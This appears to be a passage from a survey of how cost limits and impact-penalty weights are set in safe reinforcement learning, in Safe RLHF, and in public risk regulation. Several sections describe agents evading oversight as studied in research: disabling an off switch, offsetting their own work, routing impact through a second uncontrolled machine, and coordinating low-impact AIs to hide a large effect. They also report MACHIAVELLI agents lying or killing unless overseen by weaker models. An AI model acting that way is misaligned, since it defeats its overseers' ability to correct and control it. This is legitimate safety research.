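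The length of a step also matters. Liu and colleagues found that many methods exceeded the cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium's circle tasks but stayed within it in Bullet-Safety-Gym's nearly identical ones. They attribute this to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter steps. If a designer halves the step length, a robot that spends one second in a dangerous area incurs twice the cost for the same behavior.

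Liu and colleagues report each cost as a fraction of the limit and average the fractions over the three limits. An average below 1 counts as safe, which can hide violations. Suppose an agent ignores the limit and always has a cost of 30. At limits of 20, 40 and 80, the fractions are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, so the agent counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by half.

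The cut-off also affects which method looks best. In 2023, the method CDT got 54% of the highest reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks but counted as unsafe because its average cost was 1.06 times the limit. An agent that imitated only the safe recordings got 34% and counted as safe because its average cost was 0.75 times the limit. If all three limits had been 7% higher and both agents had behaved the same, CDT would also have counted as safe and would have ranked above the imitating agent because of its higher reward.

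Liu and colleagues tested seven methods, and only imitation of the safe recordings had an average cost below the limit in all three suites.

### Leaving the limit to the user

If no single limit is right, researchers can train an agent to follow many and let the user choose one later. Lin and colleagues tested this at five limits, from 20% to 100% of a maximum they set for each task. They trained their method once for all five, whereas two of the competing methods had to be retrained for each limit. Their method kept most individual episodes within the limit on most tasks and earned competitive rewards. The competing methods often exceeded the limit by a wide margin, especially when it was low. A method's results at a generous limit are therefore a poor guide to its behavior at a strict one.

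Lin and colleagues also ran the methods for ten days on a commercial advertising platform, where each advertiser sets a target for the return on its spending. The program bids for advertising slots and has to keep the average return above that target.

| Method | Increase in total payments over BCQ-Lagrangian | Share of runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' method | 7.2% | 14.7% |
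| BCORLE(λ) | 1.6% | 18.7% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0% | 22.9% |

The comparison with BCQ-Lagrangian is uneven because Lin and colleagues trained it only for the average budget, while advertisers' budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000. Retraining it for each budget would have been impractical. BCORLE(λ) is a fairer comparison because it can also adapt to different budgets. Even the best method missed the target in about one run in seven.

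This limit comes from outside the laboratory, and the person who sets it has a good claim to do so because it concerns their own money. Limits on physical harm usually lack this justification, because the people who may get hurt seldom set them.

Laws and technical standards could supply some cost limits, but they often define what counts as a violation and not how many to allow. The designer of a driving simulator can use a speed limit to decide when to add 1 to the cost, but not to justify allowing ten violations per trip. A designer who takes the law literally would set the cost limit to zero.

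An outside standard is easier to use if the cost limit is a probability. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) give each violation a cost of 1 and end the episode when one occurs. An episode then costs either 0 or 1, so without discounting, its expected cost is the probability of a violation. A limit of 0.01 would allow at most one episode in a hundred to end in a violation. Engineers similarly limit the probability that a robot's protective stop fails in an hour of operation.

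Berducci and Grosu discount later costs, which weakens the interpretation of cost as a probability of failure. If the discount factor is 0.99, a failure after 100 steps counts as only 0.37, so an agent that always fails at that point would appear to have a 37% probability of failure. Their approach makes the limit easier to understand, and therefore easier to compare with a standard, but it doesn't provide the standard. They leave the limit to the user and say that it depends on the application.

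### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Another approach is to infer what is unsafe from an expert's behaviour. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) record an expert's speed, acceleration and distance from hazards. Their program encloses the recorded values in a set of boxes and forbids everything outside them. This forbids too much, because an expert may avoid some safe places only for lack of anything to gain there.

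The method removes unnecessary rules by training a new agent and counting how often it breaks each one. If the agent often breaks a rule while seeking reward, the expert probably had a reason to respect it, so the method keeps the rule. It drops rules that the agent breaks less often than a threshold, which someone also has to choose.

Baert and colleagues argue that their method is safe because the boxes together form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. They wrongly state that joining convex shapes preserves convexity. The two boxes in their example form an L, and a straight line between the ends of the L passes outside it. The method may still work well in practice, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

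In tests on four Safety Gym tasks, agents with learned constraints came close to the expert's reward and cost. The constraints also worked fairly well for a different robot doing the same task, but much less well for a different task. The table shows the results for the Point robot, with costs measured by Safety Gym's original rules.

| Expert's task | New agent's task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
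| Reach goals | Reach goals | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Push a box | Reach goals | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Push a box | Push a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Reach goals | Push a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The rules learned from box-pushing were so strict that a new agent using them to reach goals hardly reached any. When rules learned from reaching goals were applied to box-pushing, they were so loose that the cost doubled with no gain in reward. The hazards were dangerous in the same way in both tasks, so the program had learned partly what was unsafe and partly how an expert does a particular task.

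The method learns which actions count as violations, but the designer still has to set how many to permit. The designer could use the expert's average cost in the demonstrations as the limit. In these tests, that would have been circular, because the expert was an agent trained under a cost limit. With human experts, the designer would learn how much harm skilled people cause, but not whether that harm is acceptable.

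### Cost limits for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) learns the cost of a language model's answers from human judgements, because there is no simulator that can count collisions for a language model. The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

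Dai and colleagues separate helpfulness from harm. People say which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They also label each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model learns from the judgements of helpfulness, and a cost model learns from the judgements of harm. If C(A) and C(B) are the costs of two answers, the cost model's estimate of the probability that people find A more harmful is

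P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Comparisons alone can't tell the model where zero should be. If it added 5 to every cost, all the differences and probabilities would stay the same. Dai and colleagues therefore imagine an answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and compare every real answer with it. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the resulting training loss. If people judged A more harmful than B, the model minimises

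−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B))

where s is +1 for an answer with the label "unsafe" and −1 for one with the label "safe". The last two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. On their own, they would make σ(C) the probability that people call an answer unsafe. A cost of 0 would mean a probability of 50%, a cost of 2 would mean 88%, and a cost of −2 would mean 12%. The comparison term can shift these values, so the percentages are only approximate.

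The language model is then trained to maximize reward while keeping its average cost within a limit, which *Enhancing LLM Safety* describes as "predefined". Zero is a natural choice because it is the boundary between safe and unsafe, but the method would work just as well with −1 or 1. A limit of zero doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe, since nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average of 0. Very safe answers can therefore offset a harmful one, which can't happen in Safety Gym because the lowest possible cost there is 0.

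Two papers from 2025 try to improve on this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps a threshold of zero but requires the model to meet the safety constraint with high probability, to reduce the risk that it passes by luck on a limited set of test questions. However, the paper trains its cost model only on comparisons and leaves out some of the additional terms in the loss. If the omitted terms include those that fix the position of zero, the threshold no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and meeting it with high probability would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

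*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to training the cost model on comparisons. When people compare two harmless answers, the model still has to give one of them a higher cost. Ten answers to the same question produce 45 comparisons but only ten labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push harmless answers above zero, where they count as unsafe. In the paper's two examples, Dai and colleagues' cost model assigned costs of 0.80 and 0.70 to safe answers, one of them to a question about a jailbreak scene in a book. Two examples don't show how common the problem is.

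The cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* learns from labels. It gave two answers costs of 0.05 and 0.35 and classified both as safe. On Dai and colleagues' scale, any cost above zero is unsafe, so a limit of 0.35 would mean something different for each model. The paper also replaces the adjustable Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty, so its designers choose how heavily to penalize cost as well as where to set the limit.

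### What a unit of learned cost measures

The Mainz and Magdeburg teams both measured force in newtons, so comparing their forces could show that their disagreement probably came from the pressure readings. Two teams with different cost models have no common unit for their scores. They could only have both models score the same answers and compare the results with people's judgements.

In Dai and colleagues' model, if one answer's cost is 1 higher than another's, the odds that people will judge it more harmful are about 2.7 to 1. The cost therefore measures how reliably people recognise harm rather than how much harm an answer does. Subtly wrong medical advice that could kill someone may get a lower cost than an obvious insult, because everyone agrees that the insult is harmful but few people notice the medical mistake.

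Pain thresholds also depend on human judgement, but the volunteers feel the pressure themselves, and the apparatus records the force independently of their reports. People who label answers for a cost model usually have to imagine the effect on somebody else, and their labels can't be checked against a separate measurement of the harm.

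## Setting the weight of an impact penalty

A cost limit covers only the harms that a designer has defined as costs. A household robot might scratch the floor, let the cat out or throw away a letter, and nobody can list every such mishap in advance. Some researchers have therefore proposed penalising change in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the hope of preventing, or at least bounding, the incidental harm an agent could do. An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. The penalty weight sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of change, just as the Lagrange multiplier on a cost limit sets how much it loses per unit of cost.

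An impact penalty assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot should mostly leave things as they are. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces this assumption to earlier work. But most tasks require some change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both robots do irreversible damage, but only the omelette requires it. The paper relies on the penalty's weight to separate the two cases. The penalty should exceed the benefit of crossing the room slightly faster, but not the reward for making the omelette.

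### Armstrong and Levinstein's dial

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to make even a very powerful AI safe when its goal is as crude as making paperclips. They give it the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the goal, R measures impact and μ is the penalty weight. They put an upper bound on u, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous number of paperclips.

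Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To compare the two worlds, they would describe each by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their definitions of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

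R = max |P(values | AI on) − P(values | AI off)|

A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so under this definition the penalty never exceeds μ. An AI that could gain more than μ from a drastic action would take that action. Armstrong and Levinstein say that R should have no upper bound, but this version has one, so the choice of μ matters even more.

They suggest choosing μ by starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI takes an action that increases u. They add that this "does not seem especially safe". The designer might lower μ a million times without any effect and then, with the next step, skip the safe range and enter the dangerous one. There may also be no safe range, because the mere news that the AI had achieved something could influence economic policy or AI development.

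### Two ways to measure impact

Later researchers tested more concrete measures in gridworlds, simulated floors on which an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna and colleagues calculate relative reachability as follows:

1. Choose a baseline state s′ to compare with the current state s.
2. For every possible state x, calculate its reachability from s and from s′. This is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get to x by the best route. If γ is 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there.
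3. Average the losses: d = average over all x of max(reachability from s′ − reachability from s, 0).
4. Subtract β × d from the agent's reward, where β is the penalty weight.

The relative reachability penalty rises with each vase the agent breaks, because each broken vase puts more states out of reach. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking 100.

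Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could still collect towards it after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the calculation is

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

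scale = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

agent's reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent waits and 10, 2 and 5 if it pushes a crate. The penalty is the total change, 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, and the scale is the total value of waiting, 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the push has an impact of 5/20 = 0.25. With Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17.

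The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

In these experiments, the scaling term gives the weight λ an upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty equals the scale and the scaled penalty is 1. The task reward is also 1, so finishing gives a net reward of 1 − λ, and an agent with a weight above 1 never finishes. The limit depends on the size of the reward, so if the designer multiplies all task rewards by ten, the weight must also rise tenfold to produce the same behaviour.

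### Three behaviours on six squares

A small example shows how the weight determines what an agent does. A robot stands at one end of a row of three squares, with a vase in the middle and a sealed parcel at the other end. A second row of three empty squares runs alongside. The robot earns 10 for opening the parcel and loses 1 per step. It can reach the parcel in two steps by walking through the vase or in four by walking around it, or it can stay where it is.

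The robot can stand on five squares while the vase is intact and on six once it is broken. The parcel may be sealed or open, so there are 22 states. At first the robot can reach all of them. If it walks around the vase and opens the parcel, it can no longer reach the 11 states with a sealed parcel, so its relative reachability penalty (with γ = 1) is 11/22, or 0.5. If it instead breaks the vase and opens the parcel, it can reach only 6 states and the penalty is 16/22, or about 0.73. In the table, this penalty applies once, at the end.

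| Behaviour | Reward | Impact | Score at weight 5 | Score at weight 10 | Score at weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | 8 | 0.73 | 4.4 | 0.7 | −2.9 |
| Walks around it | 6 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase at any weight below 8.8, walks around it between 8.8 and 12, and stays put above 12.

Suppose each step subtracts 2 from the reward instead of 1, perhaps because the owner is in more of a hurry. Before the impact penalty, breaking the vase now earns 6 and walking around it earns 2. The robot breaks the vase at any weight below 8.25 and stays put at any weight above it, so no weight makes it walk around. A cap of 0.6 on impact in every episode would make the robot walk around the vase in both versions, because it rules out breaking the vase however much reward the robot would gain from it.

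### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

For each penalty in each gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300. They kept the one with the best average score on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which was hidden from the agent. In one world, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. With the chosen weights, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led it to push the box aside instead of into a corner, where it would get stuck. However, the researchers chose the weights using a score that already reflected which side effect to avoid. The experiments therefore show that good weights existed in these worlds, but not that a designer who doesn't know the harm in advance could find them.

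Turner and colleagues' gridworlds also had a hidden score, which subtracted 2 for the side effect. In a world with a crate, the agent wedged it into a corner when the penalty weight was low. Five random auxiliary goals, rather than the default 30, were enough to prevent this, even though none of them involved crates.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent builds or removes patterns and should avoid disturbing green ones, though its reward for the task doesn't depend on them. Wainwright and Eckersley penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives the share of the task that the agent completed and the damage to green and yellow patterns, as a fraction of the possible maximum. Yellow patterns grow at random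 and occur only in the second task.

| Weight | Building: completed | Building: green damage | Removing amid random growth: completed | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.35 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.33 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 0.21 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 0.13 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A penalty weight that was too low to matter in one task badly hurt the agent's results in another. In the building task, a weight of 1.5 reduced the damage by almost two thirds and the work done by almost half. In the task with random growth, a weight of 0.5 made the agent far more destructive because the agent erased new yellow patterns to bring the board closer to its starting state. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 7% without reducing the damage.

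*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The paper compared this method with PPO with no penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | 28% | higher |
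| Removing, easy | about 75% | similar |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building amid random growth | 39% | 111% |

A penalty can therefore reduce side effects without lowering reward, at least for agents that haven't learned their task perfectly. But the results varied with the randomly generated levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 28%. The researchers tuned their settings on that task alone and tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar surroundings. They also tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at 1 and 5.

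### Lowering the weight until the agent is useful

In 2019, Turner and colleagues were more optimistic than Armstrong and Levinstein about starting with a high weight. They wrote that a designer can "seemingly" lower the weight until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

The robot with the parcel shows when this works. Suppose its designer starts with a weight of 20 and lowers it by 5 at a time. The robot stays put at 20 and 15 and walks around the vase at 10, where the designer stops. If the designer lowers the weight by 6 at a time, the robot stays put at 20 and 14, then breaks the vase at 8. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection to lowering the weight by any fixed amount. Smaller reductions would solve the problem here, since the safe range is 3.2 wide, but a designer wouldn't know that width beforehand. If the robot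 loses 2 for each step it walks, smaller reductions don't help, because there is no safe range.

The procedure also has the wrong stopping rule. It stops when the agent becomes useful, which is easy to see, but the agent may also be doing harm that is hard to see. In a simulator, the designer can check the vase after every trial and discard any weight at which the agent breaks it. Outside a simulator, the designer would need to know which damage to look for, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary. Even a weight that passed every check might fail if the task changed, as the doubled step cost shows.

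Lindner and colleagues add that some environments are so chaotic that an ordinary movement eventually changes the weather. Every action then has a large measured impact, so either the agent does nothing or the penalty is too weak to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, since random disturbances would affect both sides of the comparison equally. To their knowledge, nobody had built such a penalty by 2021.

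Turner and colleagues' SafeLife study did the opposite, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. An agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned its task tends to learn to do nothing. A designer could combine the two approaches by training a series of agents, raising the weight during each agent's training and lowering the final weight from one agent to the next. This search is reasonable in a simulator but would be reckless with a machine that can already hurt someone.

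### Impact without harm, and harm without impact

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kg of oxygen and another, equally productive, releases 2 kg of poison. With any penalty weight above zero, the AI would choose the reaction that releases poison, unless the weight is so high that the plant shuts down. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

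*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a more extreme example, in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

Defenders of impact penalties can answer that a good measure tracks what people care about. In attainable utility preservation, the designer can choose auxiliary goals that depend on clean air, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most. These changes would probably help, but they require the designer to specify values again. The success of random goals in the gridworlds is a better reply, because it suggests that destructive actions interfere with many goals at once. But it is weak evidence about poison and oxygen, since a random goal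 need not depend on the difference between them.

### How the baseline decides the result

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on two conveyor belts, one carrying sushi to a hungry diner and the other carrying a vase towards a fall. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The table shows the results for relative reachability with γ below 1.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
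|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase |
| The present, had the agent never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| The present, had the agent skipped only its last action | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

When the baseline is the starting state, the diner's meal counts as damage. In the second row, the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by undoing its own work after it has collected the reward. Researchers call this offsetting.

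The third baseline, stepwise inaction, passes both tests but fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If a driverless car does nothing on a bend, it crashes, so the agent isn't penalized for any damage that the crash would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but note that a default that doesn't depend on the task can be hard to define. Lindner and colleagues propose having experts design a policy known to be safe, but this can take a long time and isn't always feasible.

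Some offsetting is also desirable. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction penalizes the robot for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a short period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing. The robot would then have a reason to close the door, but not to reverse something it did years ago.

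### Splitting an impact into parts

A penalty on single actions can miss an effect that takes several steps. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off switch within two steps. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch in the next, so disabling it immediately seems to change little. With their default discount factor of 0.996, the measured penalty before scaling is 1, but a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250. They address this by simulating several more steps of inaction after each option. The agent that used this method left the switch alone. The agent that compared single steps left it alone only at weights above 1, and at those weights it never completes any task.

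An agent can also divide its impact among several machines. Attainable utility measures what the agent itself can achieve. Naiff and Goel explain that the agent could therefore build a second machine that it doesn't control and let that machine gain power. This gets around a penalty on gaining abilities, but not one on losing them.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many AIs that each have a low impact could have a large impact together, and they describe a way to exploit this. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid, and each estimates its own impact as if the other were switched off. Both estimate no impact, because one coordinate is useless alone, but together the coordinates save the Earth. The same arrangement could hide a disaster, because neither estimate would include it. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to what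 the others do, which they call a patch rather than a general solution.

### Adjusting the weight after each loss

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a program that adjusts the weight while the agent works, so the designer no longer has to find one. The program uses conformal decision theory, a 2024 method for keeping the average loss of a series of decisions near a chosen target.

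At each step, the agent rates how useful each available action would be. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score the actions. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty. The program then observes the loss, which is 0 if the action did no harm and at most 1, and updates the weight:

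λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the target violation rate, the share of decisions the designer allows to be harmful, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, so λ has no net change when one action in ten is harmful.

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

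average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

The weight can't keep rising, because above some level the agent always takes the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume to be harmless. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it can shrink slowly. For example, if the agent always takes the baseline action once λ reaches 1, and λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1, the average loss after 100 steps is only guaranteed to be at most α plus 11 percentage points.

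The basic form of the rule has no lower limit for λ, so λ can fall below zero after a long run of harmless actions. When λ is negative, the agent gains score by departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati also use a version that keeps λ at zero or above.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each with a different concern, such as honesty or fairness. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

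| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

Violation rates stayed near or below the targets. A 15% target did not reduce the reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. A 5% target reduced it by about 27% in both.

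These rates depend on what counts as a violation. Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, using the benchmark's 13 categories, and its labels determined the baseline action, the loss and the reported results. The experiment therefore shows that the program can steer the rate of labelled violations, but not that the labels capture the harm. The loss is the number of violations in the chosen action minus the number in the least harmful available action, so it can exceed 1, although the proof assumes it doesn't. It also gives a lie and a killing the same weight.

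Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for those. If the target is one catastrophe in a million decisions, the extra term in the guarantee takes 11 million decisions to fall to the size of the target, using the values above. The program also raises λ only after a catastrophe has happened.

For frequent, minor harms, α is a better number to argue about than λ. A limit of one harmful decision in twenty is easy to understand, but interpreting a weight of 0.8 requires knowing the scales on which the agent and its overseers score actions. The designer still has to choose α, and the update rule doesn't help with that choice because it works equally well at 5% and 15%. Overman and Bayati leave the choice to the user and give no reason for the three targets they tested.

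## Public risk limits and the evidence for them

Regulators of dangerous industries have to choose a numeric limit themselves, unlike Overman and Bayati. Several have published limits on the risk of death along with their reasons, and some researchers want to apply these limits to AI.

The British figures in the table come from *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986 and recounts their history in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). The aviation figure comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for airplane manufacturers.

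| Field | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| British industry | Highest tolerable risk of death for a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British industry | Highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British industry | Risk of death that counts as "broadly acceptable" for anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| US nuclear plants | Risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, within 1 mile | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
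| US nuclear plants | Risk of fatal cancer from the plant, within 10 miles | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes |
| Airplanes | Each combination of system failures that would be catastrophic | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour |

### Britain's three numbers

HSE gave its original reasons in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992). A risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced a higher risk. Someone who worked at this limit for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job.

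For the public, HSE divided the workers' limit by ten, to 1 in 10,000. It argued that workers know the risks and have some choice about them, while a plant's neighbours have no choice and include especially vulnerable people. This is a good reason for a lower limit, but it would support dividing by five or fifty equally well. HSE also noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. By 1999 the road risk had fallen to 1 in 16,800, according to HSE's later tables, but the limit stayed the same.

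A yearly risk of death of one in a million is about that of being electrocuted at home. HSE judged that a risk this small doesn't worry people or change their behaviour, provided it brings some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions. It raises the average person's yearly risk of death from all causes, roughly 1 in 100, by about one part in ten thousand.

Feasibility also influenced the numbers. In his report on the inquiry into a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point, Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could broadly achieve it. Barnes also suggested an average of 1 in 5,000 for the workers at a plant. HSE declined to make that a standard because the average depends on who counts as a worker, and a plant could meet it by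 including office staff who never go near the reactor.

An inspector can't observe a risk of 1 in 1,000, so regulators have to translate it into something measurable. Radiation workers wear dosemeters, which record their dose in millisieverts (mSv). HSE put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 per millisievert, so a dose of 20 mSv a year corresponds to the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000. The conversion is based on studies of atomic bomb survivors and radiotherapy patients, who received large doses, and on the assumption that harm stays proportional to dose at low levels. The cancer risk per millisievert is an empirical question, like the force at which a volunteer feels pain, but researchers have to extrapolate much further to estimate it.

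### A thousandth of existing risk

American law requires "adequate protection" from nuclear plants without defining it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to develop explicit safety goals. It settled on 0.1% of existing risk because it considered that low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about living there. The NRC added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had argued for 1%. The NRC's reason doesn't explain why the goal should be 0.1% instead of 0.2%.

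At British death rates for 1999, 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer would be about 1 in 387,000 a year, and 0.1% of the risk of dying from accidents and other external causes would be about 1 in 4 million a year. The American goals are therefore close to the risk HSE calls broadly acceptable, and far below the highest risk it would tolerate.

A relative goal also changes with the other risks people face. If a country halves its accident deaths, a reactor has to become twice as safe to meet the same percentage, even though living beside it is no more dangerous than before.

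The strictness of the goal also depends on the area over which risk is averaged. The NRC's 1982 and 1983 drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of the plant, which is the distance Koessler and colleagues give. The final policy uses 10 miles, because most of the significant exposure would occur within that distance. This makes the goal stricter, since distant residents with a low risk no longer pull the average down.

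### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

British aviation authorities derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ while they were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA describes three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Failures of the airplane's systems caused roughly 10% of them, which leaves 10⁻⁷ for systems.
3. An airplane has at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so each may have a probability of 10⁻⁹.

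The first two steps are rough estimates. The authorities assumed the figure of 100 because adding up the probabilities of every hazard had proved impractical. They started from the level of safety that aviation had already reached and did not assess whether one severe accident per million hours was acceptable.

If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 75,000 hours, the fleet flies 75 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.075 times on average. This fits the FAA's regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), which defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one not anticipated in the life of the whole fleet. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would average 7.5 catastrophes.

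The FAA states that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit alone isn't enough. The original British rules also did not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure was. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because airplanes designed with both the numbers and such rules have had an acceptable safety record.

### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

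HSE's limit for workers and the Concorde calculation both start from risks people already faced. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr turned this approach into a general method. He assumed that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and accidental death through trial, error and correction. If so, researchers should be able to infer from accident statistics how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Starr concluded that people accept far greater risks from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences*, contrast this use of recorded statistics with asking people in surveys what they want.

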